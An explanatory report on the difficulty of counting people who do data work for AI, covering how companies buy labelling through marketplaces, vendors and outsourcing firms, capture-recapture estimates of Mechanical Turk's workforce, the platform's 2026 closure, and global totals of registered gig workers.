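# Why data work for AI is hard to count: platform registrations, managed vendors and contractor teams

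## What is data work for AI, and how do companies buy it?

Data work is the paid labour of producing, labelling, ranking and checking the data that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems learn from examples, many of which people have to supply. A program that recognises cars needs pictures with the cars marked. A chatbot needs good sample answers and judgments about which of two answers is better. Most large technology companies buy this work from outside through websites, specialist suppliers and outsourcing firms. Each way of buying produces different records of the workers, which is why nobody knows with any precision how many there are.

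The tasks vary widely in difficulty and price. A worker given street photographs may only sort them into categories, or may draw a rectangle around each car. The most exacting of these tasks is semantic segmentation, in which the worker assigns every pixel to an object. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) gives the prices clients pay as one or two cents for a simple categorisation, less than ten cents for rectangles and a few dollars for a segmented image.

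Before a speech system is released, workers record themselves reading short sentences aloud, to give the software examples of many accents. After release, other workers check how the software interpreted users' speech. One transcriber whom Tubaro and her co-authors interviewed spent six months listening to clips of 3 to 15 seconds from a virtual assistant, correcting the automatic transcript and tagging any background noise that might explain a mistake.

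For chatbots, workers commonly rank several answers to one prompt by quality, and the developer then trains the model on those rankings. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes the general labellers who have done most of this work from subject experts, such as doctors and lawyers, who label material in their own field. Experts now also write grading criteria. A computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to list what a good one must contain. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals.

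Any count of data workers depends on how data work is defined. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) excludes software engineers, as well as social media moderators whose decisions do not feed into an AI system. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* includes moderation among data work tasks. The websites that offer labelling tasks also offer consumer surveys and academic questionnaires, so some of their busiest users may do little data work for AI.

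### One labelling job, three ways to buy it

Suppose that a company developing driver-assistance software has 100,000 street photographs and wants an outline around every car.

The company can post the job on an open marketplace, a website where any client can offer small tasks to any registered worker. Amazon Mechanical Turk was the most famous of these until it closed on 30 September 2026, according to its *FAQs*; Microworkers operates on a similar model. The company's own engineers split the job into small tasks, write the instructions and set the price. Workers open an account and pick tasks rather than being recruited in the ordinary sense. Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* described the site as only a "venue" and disclaimed responsibility for screening anyone. The client, which Amazon called a "requester", paid the worker through Amazon's payment system and paid Amazon a fee.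 It could reject a task for good cause and then owed nothing for it. The client had to check the outlines itself, and Muldoon and colleagues point out that a client typically cannot send poor work back to such a platform for correction.

This leaves outsiders to count accounts. The marketplace may publish its total of registered profiles, and a researcher can post a task and see who responds, since anyone can become a client. Amazon's rules for Mechanical Turk allowed each person one account and forbade sharing it. If everyone had complied, each profile would have represented exactly one person, though not necessarily one who did any work.

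Alternatively, the company can hand the photographs to a managed vendor, which recruits, trains, checks and pays the workers and sells the finished data. The client never meets the workers. Florian Schmidt, who studies online labour, uses the term "crowd-AI stack" for the vendor's layered process, in which software and groups of workers take turns producing and checking the data. For the street photographs, software might draw rough outlines for workers to adjust. *Fabricar os dados* (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2024) draws on Schmidt's account to describe how workers join. Applicants sit tests and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then receive a part-time contract to complete a set number of hours or tasks each day, at an hourly rate the platform fixes.

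Outsiders see much less of the work that goes through a vendor. The vendor decides who gets which task, so a researcher cannot post one and watch the response. Workers may not register under the vendor's name either. Scale AI, a large American data company, recruited labellers in Kenya through a subsidiary called Remotasks, and Privacy International cites an investigation in which labellers there did not know that the two were connected. Any headcount comes from the vendor, which has an incentive to give a high number to impress customers.

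The third option is to engage people for this one project, either as individual contractors or as a team inside an outsourcing firm. A project contractor is a self-employed person whom a vendor engages for one client project at a time. Contractors could outline cars, but the better-documented cases involve professional work. The journalist Josh Dzieza followed one such case in an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, which appears in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A content marketer with the pseudonym Katya answered a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link led her to a different company, Mercor, which sells training data. She did a webcam interview run by software, signed a contract, and accepted a background check and monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people who were writing prompts,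 ideal answers and grading criteria for someone they knew only as "the client". The project stopped two days later, and within days she had an offer for another one.

Katya would count as one profile and two engagements, and as either an active worker or an unemployed marketer, depending on the week a statistician picks. Mercor holds her contract and payment records. The client's name does not appear in anything she saw.

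An outsourcing firm, often called a business process outsourcing firm or BPO, fulfils the contract with its own staff or hired teams, often in an office. The firm recruits and pays the workers, and the client pays the firm. In 2023, Muldoon and his co-authors did fieldwork at the Kenyan and Ugandan centres of Sama, a BPO that specialises in data for computer vision. Sama recorded which kinds of annotation each worker had trained in, so that it could staff large projects quickly. Quality checkers at such a firm can pass a puzzling photograph up to the client, who then amends the instructions. The client can also return a bad batch for revision.

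These workers don't need a public profile. An outsider has only the firm's total headcount to go on, and that can be badly misleading. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) identifies 17 firms that do data labelling or content moderation in Africa and has size data for ten of them. It lists Teleperformance Nigeria with 410,000 employees, which cannot be the number of people labelling data in Nigeria.

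Some companies use more than one channel. Clickworker, a German platform, runs an open marketplace and a managed service, and also gives its workers access to UHRS, Microsoft's internal platform for labelling tasks. Its total of registered workers covers people in all of these arrangements. Some AI companies also employ labellers directly, and no platform's total includes them.

### The claim that platform counts fall short

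Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) studied data workers in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that some data workers find work outside freely accessible online markets, so the market must be larger than any count of registered users on the most popular platforms. They also say it is becoming harder to track.

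The study's argument rests on three kinds of evidence. Schmidt's work documents the move from general-purpose marketplaces to specialised vendors. Two studies by Milagros Miceli and co-authors report long-term contractors who negotiate large deals with clients and hire teams to carry them out. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, in their book *Ghost Work*, describe platforms that vendors run for a single technology company. This evidence establishes that the other channels exist but, as the study presents it, doesn't show how many people work through them, even though the study's conclusion is about size.

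The claim about tracking is easier to accept. Researchers were able to study Mechanical Turk more closely than any other platform because it was open to them. Its closure removes the easiest place to check a company's figures against the number of people who actually respond to a task.

### Four meanings of "size"

There are at least four ways to measure the size of a market for data work. The first is registered profiles, the accounts people have opened, whether or not they ever worked. The second is active workers, the people who did paid work in a stated period. The third is hours worked, which can be divided by the hours of one full-time job to give full-time equivalents, and the fourth is the amount of money involved.

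The table shows how far these can diverge in an invented market, using figures for the same month in three successive years. A full-time month is 160 hours.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered profiles | 100,000 | 150,000 | 160,000 |
| People active in the month | 10,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Hours per active person | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Total hours | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
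| Full-time equivalents | 625 | 750 | 125 |
| Average pay per hour | $5 | $4 | $60 |
| Total pay | $500,000 | $480,000 | $1,200,000 |

In the second year, the number of profiles rises by half because old accounts stay on the books while new ones arrive. The number of active workers falls by 60 per cent, but each works longer hours at a lower rate, so total hours rise by a fifth and pay falls by 4 per cent. In the third year, clients replace most routine labelling with professional work. Hours fall by five-sixths and total pay more than doubles. Either year could look like growth or collapse, depending on the row chosen.

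The pay rates are plausible. Casilli and colleagues cite an International Labour Organization average of $3.30 an hour for data workers on platforms, so one hour from a professional at $100 an hour costs as much as about thirty hours from these workers. Clients also spend more than workers receive, because the vendor or marketplace takes a cut.

Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. About 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to a company figure translated by 凤凰网, or roughly one for every 170 experts claimed. Workers create a profile before they browse for openings, according to Contrary Research, which helps explain the gap. Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. These figures come from different dates, but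 if Mercor pays that amount seven days a week, they imply about $470 per active worker per week. At the $45 an hour in Katya's advertisement, that is about ten hours' work each, which makes the 30,000 workers equivalent to around 8,000 full-time staff.

The number of profiles can also differ from the number of people for reasons other than idle accounts. One person may have accounts on several platforms, which is known as multi-homing, and adding up the platforms' totals then counts that person several times. Viana Braz and colleagues surveyed 477 Brazilian users of Microworkers and found that 342 had also worked on other platforms. Account sharing leads to an undercount, because several people using one login are counted as one.

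The 2024 claim is therefore harder to establish than it sounds. Let R be the number of registered profiles on the best-known platforms, A the number of people behind them who work in a given month, and O the number who work only elsewhere. The market, counted in working people, exceeds the registered total only if A + O is greater than R. This requires O to exceed R − A, the surplus of profiles over people working, rather than just be above zero.

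That surplus can be large. In *Counting 'micro-workers'* (2020), three of the same researchers, Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli, estimated that about 260,000 people in France had registered on seven platforms for small online tasks, after correcting for people registered on more than one, and that about 50,000 were active at least monthly. They speculated that perhaps 15,000 were very active, and described the registration totals that platforms publish as a likely overestimate. Their numbers are orders of magnitude from different methods, so the differences between them are rough. On these figures, France would need some 210,000 more people working only through other channels each month before working people outnumbered registrations. The 2024 study repeats the 260,000 as the number of workers participating in French platforms, without identifying it as a count of registrations.

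O may also vary by country. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) notes that companies, call centres and start-ups do some of the recruiting, but places most data workers on global platforms, which would keep O small there. However, it lists Appen among those platforms, while Viana Braz and his co-authors class Appen with the specialised vendors. The French count also includes Appen, despite the company's formal application process and closed way of working. Some of the people assumed to be missing from platform counts may therefore already be in them.

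## How many people worked on Mechanical Turk?

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to label data for its own shop, then launched it in 2005, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside.

For at least eleven years, Amazon told clients that they could reach more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) cites the figure, and *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports that it was on Amazon's website in August 2017. It was still in the product documentation when Amazon announced the site's closure in August 2026.

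The number almost certainly refers to accounts. Stewart and colleagues describe the 500,000 as registered workers. So does a 2015 World Bank report cited in Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, which adds that not all of them were active. Registering took little effort. According to Mechanical Turk's help pages, applicants gave a name, email address, password and country of residence, and Amazon promised a decision within three business days. American workers also had to supply tax details before their first task, but nobody had to complete a task to hold an account.

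The figure doesn't look like a running total either. Difallah and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of new workers arrived every year, so the number of accounts should have climbed far past 500,000 by 2026 unless Amazon was deleting old ones at a similar pace. "More than 500,000" may have been true throughout, but only as a minimum. Most workers also appear to have been in just two of the 190 countries. In the survey by Difallah and colleagues, 75 per cent of respondents were in the United States and 16 per cent in India.

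Others sometimes overstated what the same number measured. In 2013 the New York Times wrote of 500,000 "active workers", in a passage reproduced in NYU Stern's *Prof. Panos Ipeirotis' research on Mechanical Turk* (2013). Amazon processed the payments, so it could presumably have counted the people who were earning. When Inverse asked how many made a living on the site, Amazon replied that it had no such statistics and collected no demographic data beyond workers' country.

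### Counting people by catching them twice

Ecologists use a standard method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check how many are marked. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, so the total is about five times the number they marked.

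Difallah and colleagues applied this method to Mechanical Turk workers. Starting on 26 March 2015, they posted a questionnaire on the platform every 15 minutes, asking for details such as age, income and location. It paid five cents, took about 30 seconds, and was open to each worker only once every 30 days. Each account's unique identifier served as the mark.

In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. In June, 2,828 did, and 593 of them had also answered in April. The April group therefore made up 593 / 2,828 of the June sample, or about 21 per cent. If it also made up 21 per cent of the whole workforce, then the size of that workforce, N, is:

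N = 2,812 × 2,828 / 593 ≈ 13,410

That is less than 3 per cent of Amazon's figure. However, the formula, known as the Lincoln estimator, relies on nobody leaving between the samples and everyone being equally likely to appear in them, and neither was true on Mechanical Turk.

Departures make the estimate too high. A worker who answered in April and quit in May could not be caught again in June, so the overlap shrinks, and a small overlap looks like a large population. Difallah and colleagues compared 100,000 random pairs of 30-day periods and found that the estimate rose as the gap between the two periods widened. Growth of the platform can't explain this, because pairs with the same gap gave similar answers whether they came from early or late in the study. The researchers therefore allowed workers to leave at a constant rate:

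N = e^(−λt) × n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples, m is the overlap, t is the number of days between them and λ is the daily rate of departure. Workers had an estimated half-life of 404 days, meaning that half of those present on a given day would be gone 404 days later. At that rate, about 10 per cent of the April group had left by June, which reduces 13,410 to about 12,100. The average estimate over the whole study was also around 12,000.

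Assuming that everyone is equally likely to appear causes a larger error, in the opposite direction. About 3,000 people answered each month. If they came from 12,000 equally willing workers, each would have had a 25 per cent chance of answering in any month, and someone who stayed for all 28 months would have answered about seven times. Far more people than this would predict answered only once, or answered almost every month. Indian workers' odds of taking part were 46 per cent higher than other workers'.

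The estimate of 12,000 is also inconsistent with the study's own count of respondents. By 31 July 2017, after 859 days, 39,461 different people had answered the questionnaire. A workforce of 12,000 with a half-life of 404 days would have included only about 30,000 different people over that time, fewer than the number who answered.

### Correcting for keen and occasional workers

The size of the error depends on how much workers differ. A worker's propensity to take part, a, is the probability that they are active and willing to answer at a given time. E[a] is the average of a across all N workers, and Var(a) is the variance, which measures how widely the values of a are spread around that average.

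Suppose that the researchers draw a sample of n₁ workers. A worker of average propensity has a chance of n₁/N of being in it, and someone with twice the average propensity has about twice the chance. For a worker with propensity a, the probability is therefore approximately:

(n₁/N) × (a/E[a])

The chance of appearing in both samples is the product of two such terms:

(n₁ × n₂/N²) × (a²/E[a]²)

Adding this up over all N workers gives the expected overlap:

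m = (n₁ × n₂/N) × (E[a²]/E[a]²)

The average of the squares, E[a²], always equals Var(a) + E[a]², so this becomes:

m = (n₁ × n₂/N) × (1 + Var(a)/E[a]²)

If all workers are equally likely to appear in a sample, the variance of that likelihood, a, is zero and the Lincoln formula is correct. Otherwise, the overlap is too large, because the more active workers tend to appear in both samples. The formula then gives the true number divided by 1 + Var(a)/E[a]².

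If propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, so Var(a)/E[a]² is (1/12)/(1/4), or 1/3. The correction factor is then 4/3, and the simple method gives 75 per cent of the true number, so a workforce of 20,000 would look like 15,000. Online behaviour is usually much more lopsided, with a few people who are always there and many who rarely are. Difallah and colleagues give an example of such a distribution where the simple method is wrong by a factor of 20.

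Two samples aren't enough to reveal how propensities vary, so the researchers used all 28 months. They assumed that the chance of catching a worker in a given month follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They then chose the curve that best matched the number of people who had answered once, twice, three times and so on. That curve implies that 77.93 per cent of workers would never have answered at all. The 39,461 who did answer must then be the remaining 22.07 per cent:

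N = 39,461 / (1 − 0.7793) ≈ 178,800

More than three-quarters of this total are people the researchers never observed, and their estimated number depends heavily on the choice of curve. The statistician Anne Chao's method, which doesn't assume a beta distribution, gives a lower bound of 97,579. Another method, which sorts workers into three groups with different habits, gives 125,000 to 130,000, though the result is sensitive to the number of groups. Difallah and colleagues conclude that there were at least 100,000 to 200,000 workers.

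### A pool over 28 months, not a workforce on one day

The figure of 178,800 includes everyone who was available at any point in the 28 months. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers treated these people as a single group and ignored arrivals and departures. Someone who quit in May 2015 and someone who joined in July 2017 both count, although they were never on the site together.

The half-life allows a rough estimate of how many people were on the platform at once. At that rate of turnover, more than three-quarters of the people present at the start of the 859 days had left by the end. Difallah and colleagues found that arrivals roughly balanced departures. If so, a pool of 178,800 over the whole period corresponds to about 72,000 people on an average day, and the lower bound of 97,579 corresponds to about 39,000. These estimates count everyone who might still have taken a task,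 whether or not they worked that day.

The study estimates the number of workers available at any given moment by multiplying the pool of 178,800 by the average propensity, about 1.4 per cent, which gives roughly 2,450. This is its least convincing result, because the 1.4 per cent is the chance of appearing in a monthly sample, and the size of those samples depended on how often the researchers posted the questionnaire. They posted one every 15 minutes, or 2,880 in a 30-day month, and workers completed nearly all of them (2,812 in April 2015). Posting twice as many would probably have reached more people and raised the estimate, even if no more people were working at any given moment. The order of magnitude may still be right. Panos Ipeirotis, who co-wrote the study, later estimated that several thousand people were doing tasks at any moment, according to a New York Times passage quoted in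 NYU Stern's *Professor Panos Ipeirotis' research on Mechanical Turk is mentioned* (2019).

### Why other researchers got 7,300 and 250,810

Stewart and colleagues estimated how many different people a university laboratory could expect to reach. They combined records from seven laboratories in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, which had run 114,460 sessions with 33,408 people between January 2012 and March 2015. They treated each quarter as a sample and allowed for workers joining and leaving. The average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in a quarter. All seven together could reach only about 11,800, so the laboratories were largely studying the same people.

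The number is so low partly because of how laboratories recruit. Most of the seven laboratories accepted only workers in the United States with a good record of approved tasks. A study also closes once it has enough participants, which favours people who spot new tasks quickly. This would explain why the smallest batches drew on an estimated 3,400 workers and the largest on 11,400. Higher pay did not attract a larger pool, with an estimate of 8,400 workers for the worst-paid studies and 6,200 for the best-paid. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the most active workers get to tasks first and crowd out the others.

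Because some workers turned up unusually often, Stewart and colleagues repeated the analysis without anyone who had appeared in ten or more of the 13 quarters. The combined estimate rose only slightly, from 11,800 to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues reply that this shortcut doesn't work, because the remaining workers still differ greatly from one another. They are right about the mathematics, and 7,300 is far too low as an estimate of everyone on the platform. But Stewart and colleagues say they are estimating only the workers available to researchers, and people who log in twice a year are little help to a psychologist who wants 1,000 new participants next month.

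CloudResearch, formerly TurkPrime, could count workers directly. Its software helped academics run studies on Mechanical Turk, and by 2019 its database covered more than 100,000 studies. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) report in *Tapped out or barely tapped?* that 250,810 workers had completed at least one task posted through the software. Moss and Litman explain in *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?* that this is a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who never took one of those tasks. About 90 per cent of the workers counted were in the United States, compared with 75 per cent in the survey by Difallah and colleagues. Many academics recruit only Americans, so the database probably misses many workers elsewhere.

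The count of 250,810 is higher than 178,800 partly because it covers about four years rather than 28 months. CloudResearch's annual figures are easier to compare. Each year from 2016 to 2018, between 80,000 and 85,000 American workers took at least one task, and more than half of them were new. If 39,000 to 72,000 people were on the platform on an average day, and three-quarters of them were American, the same turnover would produce about 48,000 to 88,000 American workers in a year. The two sources are therefore compatible, and CloudResearch's minimum suggests that the true number is in the upper part of that range.

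| Number | Whom it covers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | Registered accounts, whether or not the holder worked | Undated | Amazon |
| 250,810 | Workers who completed a task through TurkPrime | About four years | Robinson and colleagues |
| 178,800 | Estimated pool of workers who could have answered a survey | 28 months | Difallah and colleagues |
| 80,000–85,000 | American workers who completed a task through TurkPrime | One year | Robinson and colleagues |
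| 15,000–30,000 | American workers who completed a task through TurkPrime | One month | Robinson and colleagues |
| 11,800 | Workers within reach of seven laboratories together | One quarter | Stewart and colleagues |
| 7,300 | Workers within reach of an average laboratory | One quarter | Stewart and colleagues |

How many people worked on Mechanical Turk depends mostly on the length of time counted. At least a quarter of a million people worked on it over several years in the 2010s, compared with tens of thousands over a month.

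Even the monthly number is larger than the number of people who did most of the work. Robinson and colleagues found that the most active 5.7 per cent of workers, fewer than 5,000 Americans a year, completed 42.2 per cent of the tasks in their database. The 72.4 per cent of workers who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks each on Mechanical Turk did only 12.3 per cent of the work. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate, based on workers' own reports, that between 3,011 and 8,582 people did 80 per cent of all tasks on the site. A count of full-time equivalents would be much closer to these numbers than to 250,810.

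None of these figures is a count of data workers alone. CloudResearch's customers were mostly academics, and its total of 250,810 includes people who only filled in psychology questionnaires for them but excludes people who only labelled images for technology companies.

### The closure

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in two stages. On 30 June 2026, Classmethod (2026) published a summary of planned changes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, listing 30 July as the date Mechanical Turk would stop accepting new customers. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported that existing customers could keep using the site but would get no new features. In late August, Amazon announced that the site would close on 30 September. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls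 that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon's email arrived two days after the first headlines.

Amazon said only that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". Krista Pawloski began working on the site in 2008 and became an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times, she writes that Amazon had been quietly withdrawing from the site for years while competitors took its business. Workers' use of AI had also made the results less valuable to clients who wanted human judgment. The Next Web cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46 per cent of workers used AI models to complete their tasks. Prolific, a rival that recruits research participants, says academics had been leaving because of declining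 data quality, although it has an interest in saying so.

Amazon advised existing customers to move to "a third-party solution" without recommending one. Some insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk and had about five weeks to find an alternative, according to Pawloski. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as newer competitors, and Pawloski adds Outlier, Appen and Telus. Some of these are managed vendors, whose workers are harder for outsiders to count.

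Nobody outside Amazon knows how many people lost work on 30 September. The Next Web notes that Amazon has not said how many workers were still active, and the estimates from Stewart, Difallah and CloudResearch all stop by 2019. Kauffman, a former worker who organised with Turkopticon, writes that hundreds of thousands of workers would lose the platform and its income. CloudResearch's figures support that number as a count of everyone who had ever worked there, but not of those still earning in 2026, after years of decline.

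Researchers can no longer run experiments to find out how many people worked on Mechanical Turk. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) reports that the company's tool stopped running Mechanical Turk studies on the day of the closure. Stewart and colleagues used files of worker identifiers that any client could download from the site, and Amazon Mechanical Turk will keep transaction histories available only until 28 January 2027. Researchers could still use capture-recapture on another open marketplace, such as Microworkers, but to count workers at a managed vendor they would need the company's records.

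## What do totals of registered users across platforms measure?

Researchers estimate how many people do paid tasks online worldwide by adding up the registered users of hundreds of platforms, which gives totals of more than 150 million. These totals cover every kind of online freelancing, including graphic design and programming, and many of the account holders have probably never completed a job. Journalists and academics still sometimes quote them as the number of people who train AI.

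### From 163 million profiles to 9 million people

Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How many online workers are there in the world?*, compiled a list of 351 platforms from a company database, an earlier survey and web searches. They included only work that people deliver and get paid for over the internet, which rules out ride-hailing and food delivery. For 162 of the platforms, they found public figures for registered workers, which added up to 140 million profiles.

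Four platforms account for about 63 per cent of those profiles. The three largest are Freelancer, with 31 million, and the Chinese sites epwk.com and zbj.com, with 23 million each. All three are general freelancing sites rather than specialists in data.

For the other 189 platforms, the researchers trained a model to predict the number of profiles from web traffic and Google searches. When they tested it on platforms held back from training, the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was only 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The typical error was 577,000 profiles per platform, although the average prediction for the 189 platforms was only about 120,000. This weakness has little effect on the total, because the predictions add 23 million profiles, or 14 per cent of the final 163 million. Even their upper limit of 65 million would bring the total to 205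 million.

The next steps convert profiles into people. On the platforms that publish the information, an average of 8.6 per cent of registered users had ever worked, which reduces 163 million profiles to 14 million. Because one person may work on several platforms, the researchers divided by 1.83, the average number of platforms per worker in several surveys. They then multiplied by 1.21 to allow for people who share an account:

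163 million × 0.086 ÷ 1.83 × 1.21 ≈ 9.3 million

They repeated the calculation for people who had done substantial work, defined as completing at least ten projects or earning at least $1,000. Only 2 per cent of profiles met this test, which gave a total of 2.2 million people.

Neither result covers a particular period, so neither measures how many workers are active. Someone who completed one translation ten years ago and never returned is among the 9.3 million.

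### The share of users who have ever worked

The weakest step in the estimate is the 8.6 per cent average for the share of registered users who had ever worked. Kässi and colleagues found this share for only seven of the 351 platforms. It ranged from 0.2 to 36.8 per cent, with a median of 1.3 per cent. Without the highest platform, the mean would fall from 8.6 to 3.9 per cent. The figure for substantial work comes from six platforms and is just as skewed, with a mean of 2 per cent and a median of 0.3 per cent.

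The table repeats the calculation with the medians.

| | Ever worked (mean) | Ever worked (median) | Worked substantially (mean) | Worked substantially (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 163 million profiles | 8.6% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Profiles | 14 million | 2.1 million | 3.3 million | 490,000 |
| After dividing by 1.83 | 7.7 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 270,000 |
| After multiplying by 1.21 | 9.3 million | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | 320,000 |

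The median isn't necessarily more accurate than the mean. Both give a tiny platform the same weight as a huge one, whereas the calculation requires the share of all profiles that have ever been used for work. Suppose one platform has 30 million profiles, of which 1 per cent have ever been used for work, and another has 100,000, of which 37 per cent have. The simple average is 19 per cent, which implies 5.7 million workers across the two. The true number is 337,000, or 1.1 per cent of the profiles. The simple average would be too low instead if the biggest platforms also had the highest shares of profiles used for work.

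Kässi and his co-authors acknowledge that their sample is too small for a formal confidence interval. They use the highest observed share to calculate an upper limit of 75 million people who have ever worked through a platform. They don't give a lower limit, but applying the lowest share in their data to their lowest estimate of registrations would give about 300,000, roughly 1/250 of the upper limit.

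Registered users are much easier to count than people who have worked. Estimates of how many had worked also changed between versions of *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (2021). The April preprint gave 19 million profiles that had ever worked and 5 million that had worked substantially. By October, these estimates had fallen to 14 million and 3.3 million, while the total number of profiles remained at 163 million.

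### People with several accounts, and accounts with several people

Kässi and colleagues took the figure of 1.83 platforms per worker from surveys by the International Labour Organization and by academics. About 48 per cent of respondents used only one platform. The respondents were a convenience sample, and there is reason to suspect that the average is too high. If researchers recruit through platforms, a person who uses four of them has more chances of seeing the survey than a person who uses one. Data workers may also differ from other freelancers. In the Brazilian survey of Microworkers users, 72 per cent had also worked on other platforms, compared with 52 per cent in the surveys Kässi and colleagues used.

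There is less evidence on account sharing. In the surveys, 21 per cent of workers said they had recently hired local people, family or friends to do work they had obtained online, or had at some point worked through an account that was shared or belonged to someone else. Kässi and colleagues assumed that each of these workers' accounts represented two people, an average of 1.21 people per account across all accounts. A worker who hires a team of ten therefore counts as two people.

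Account sharing may hide many people where one person with a good account wins the work and distributes it to others. But sharing would have to be very common to offset the double counting of workers who use several platforms. If each worker uses 1.83 platforms on average, the average working account would need 1.83 people behind it for the number of people to equal the number of working accounts. Correcting for both with the researchers' figures reduces the count by about a third.

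### The World Bank's 154 to 435 million

In 2023, the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the global labour force. The low and high figures come from different methods that count different things, so the range is not a margin of error around one estimate.

The lower figure is a count of registrations like the one by Kässi and colleagues, but it covers more platforms. The World Bank's researchers found the number of registered workers for about 60 per cent of the platforms and predicted the rest from web traffic. They then divided the total by 1.834 to allow for people with several accounts and got 154 million people, which implies about 282 million profiles before the correction. The divisor came from asking people which platforms they worked on. Many people presumably also have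 accounts on platforms where they have never worked, so the 154 million probably still includes some people more than once.

The researchers estimated how many of these people were active from visits to each platform's website. They took the number of unique monthly visitors, removed those who left without clicking on anything, and assumed that 75.5 per cent of the rest were workers rather than clients. They then divided by the number of registered workers. The result was 52 million active workers, although the chapter's conclusion gives 60 million.

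This measures interest in work as much as work itself, because a person who logs in, finds no tasks and leaves can count as active. On some platforms the formula produced more active workers than registered ones, so the researchers capped the active share at 100 per cent. They also corrected the registrations for multi-homing but not the visits, so someone who visits two platforms may count twice. These problems help explain why the World Bank estimates that 52 million people are active in a month, while Kässi and colleagues estimate that only 9.3 million have ever completed a job.

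The upper figure comes from a World Bank survey run through RIWI, a company that shows questionnaires to internet users who mistype a web address or follow a dead link. Between June and August 2022, 7,015 people in 17 low- and middle-income countries completed the survey. Of these, 956 were online gig workers, identified mainly by whether they had done short online tasks or jobs through a website or app in the past 12 months.

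The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's internet users, then used web traffic to extend the results to neighbouring countries. For example, they estimated that Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had 17.5 million online gig workers. The three countries generated 80.6 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's traffic to gig platforms, so the estimate for the whole region was 17.5 / 0.806, or 21.7 million. The regional estimates added up to 412.5 million workers.

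The survey did not cover North America, so the researchers took an older estimate of 44 million registered users in the United States and Europe and assumed that half were American. This added 22 million and brought the total to about 435 million. The total therefore combines people who reported doing some work with people who had only registered.

China accounts for more than half of the gap between the two ends of the range. The web traffic data largely miss Chinese platforms, whereas the survey included China. Without China, the survey estimate falls from 435 million to 283 million. The survey estimate also includes anyone who did even one task in a year, and 106 million of the workers it counts are "marginal", meaning they spend less than ten hours a week on gig work and earn less than a quarter of their income from it.

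The survey probably overestimates as well. Other researchers have found that RIWI's method reaches too many young, male and educated people. The World Bank also warns of an upward bias because it surveyed countries with more gig workers than their neighbours. It checked its results for Vietnam and the Philippines against estimates based on Vietnam's labour force survey. The two sets of estimates were fairly close for people who rely mainly on gig work, but the World Bank's were more than four times as high when it included all other gig workers.

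The lower figure isn't a safe minimum either, because it counts registrations. The World Bank's own estimates of how many people work range from 52 million to 435 million.

### How online gig workers became data workers

Early coverage described the World Bank's numbers correctly. In 2023, KSL's *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections* reported up to 435 million online gig workers and gave examples of their tasks, from image tagging to software development. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, also explained that the total covered both freelancing and micro-tasks.

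Later writers often relabeled the workers in the World Bank's estimate. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) attributes to the World Bank an estimate of 150 to 430 million "data laborers". RESET's *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* gives the original range of 154 to 435 million, but as the number of people who curate and label data for AI. In the trailer for the 2025 documentary *In the Belly of AI*, the sociologist Milagros Miceli cites a World Bank report for figures of around 150 million and 430 million data workers.

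The World Bank did not make this claim, but its definition in *The demand for online gig workers* may have made the mistake easier. The definition's first examples of online gig work are data entry and image tagging, ahead of graphic design and web development. A reader interested in AI could easily take the whole category to be data work.

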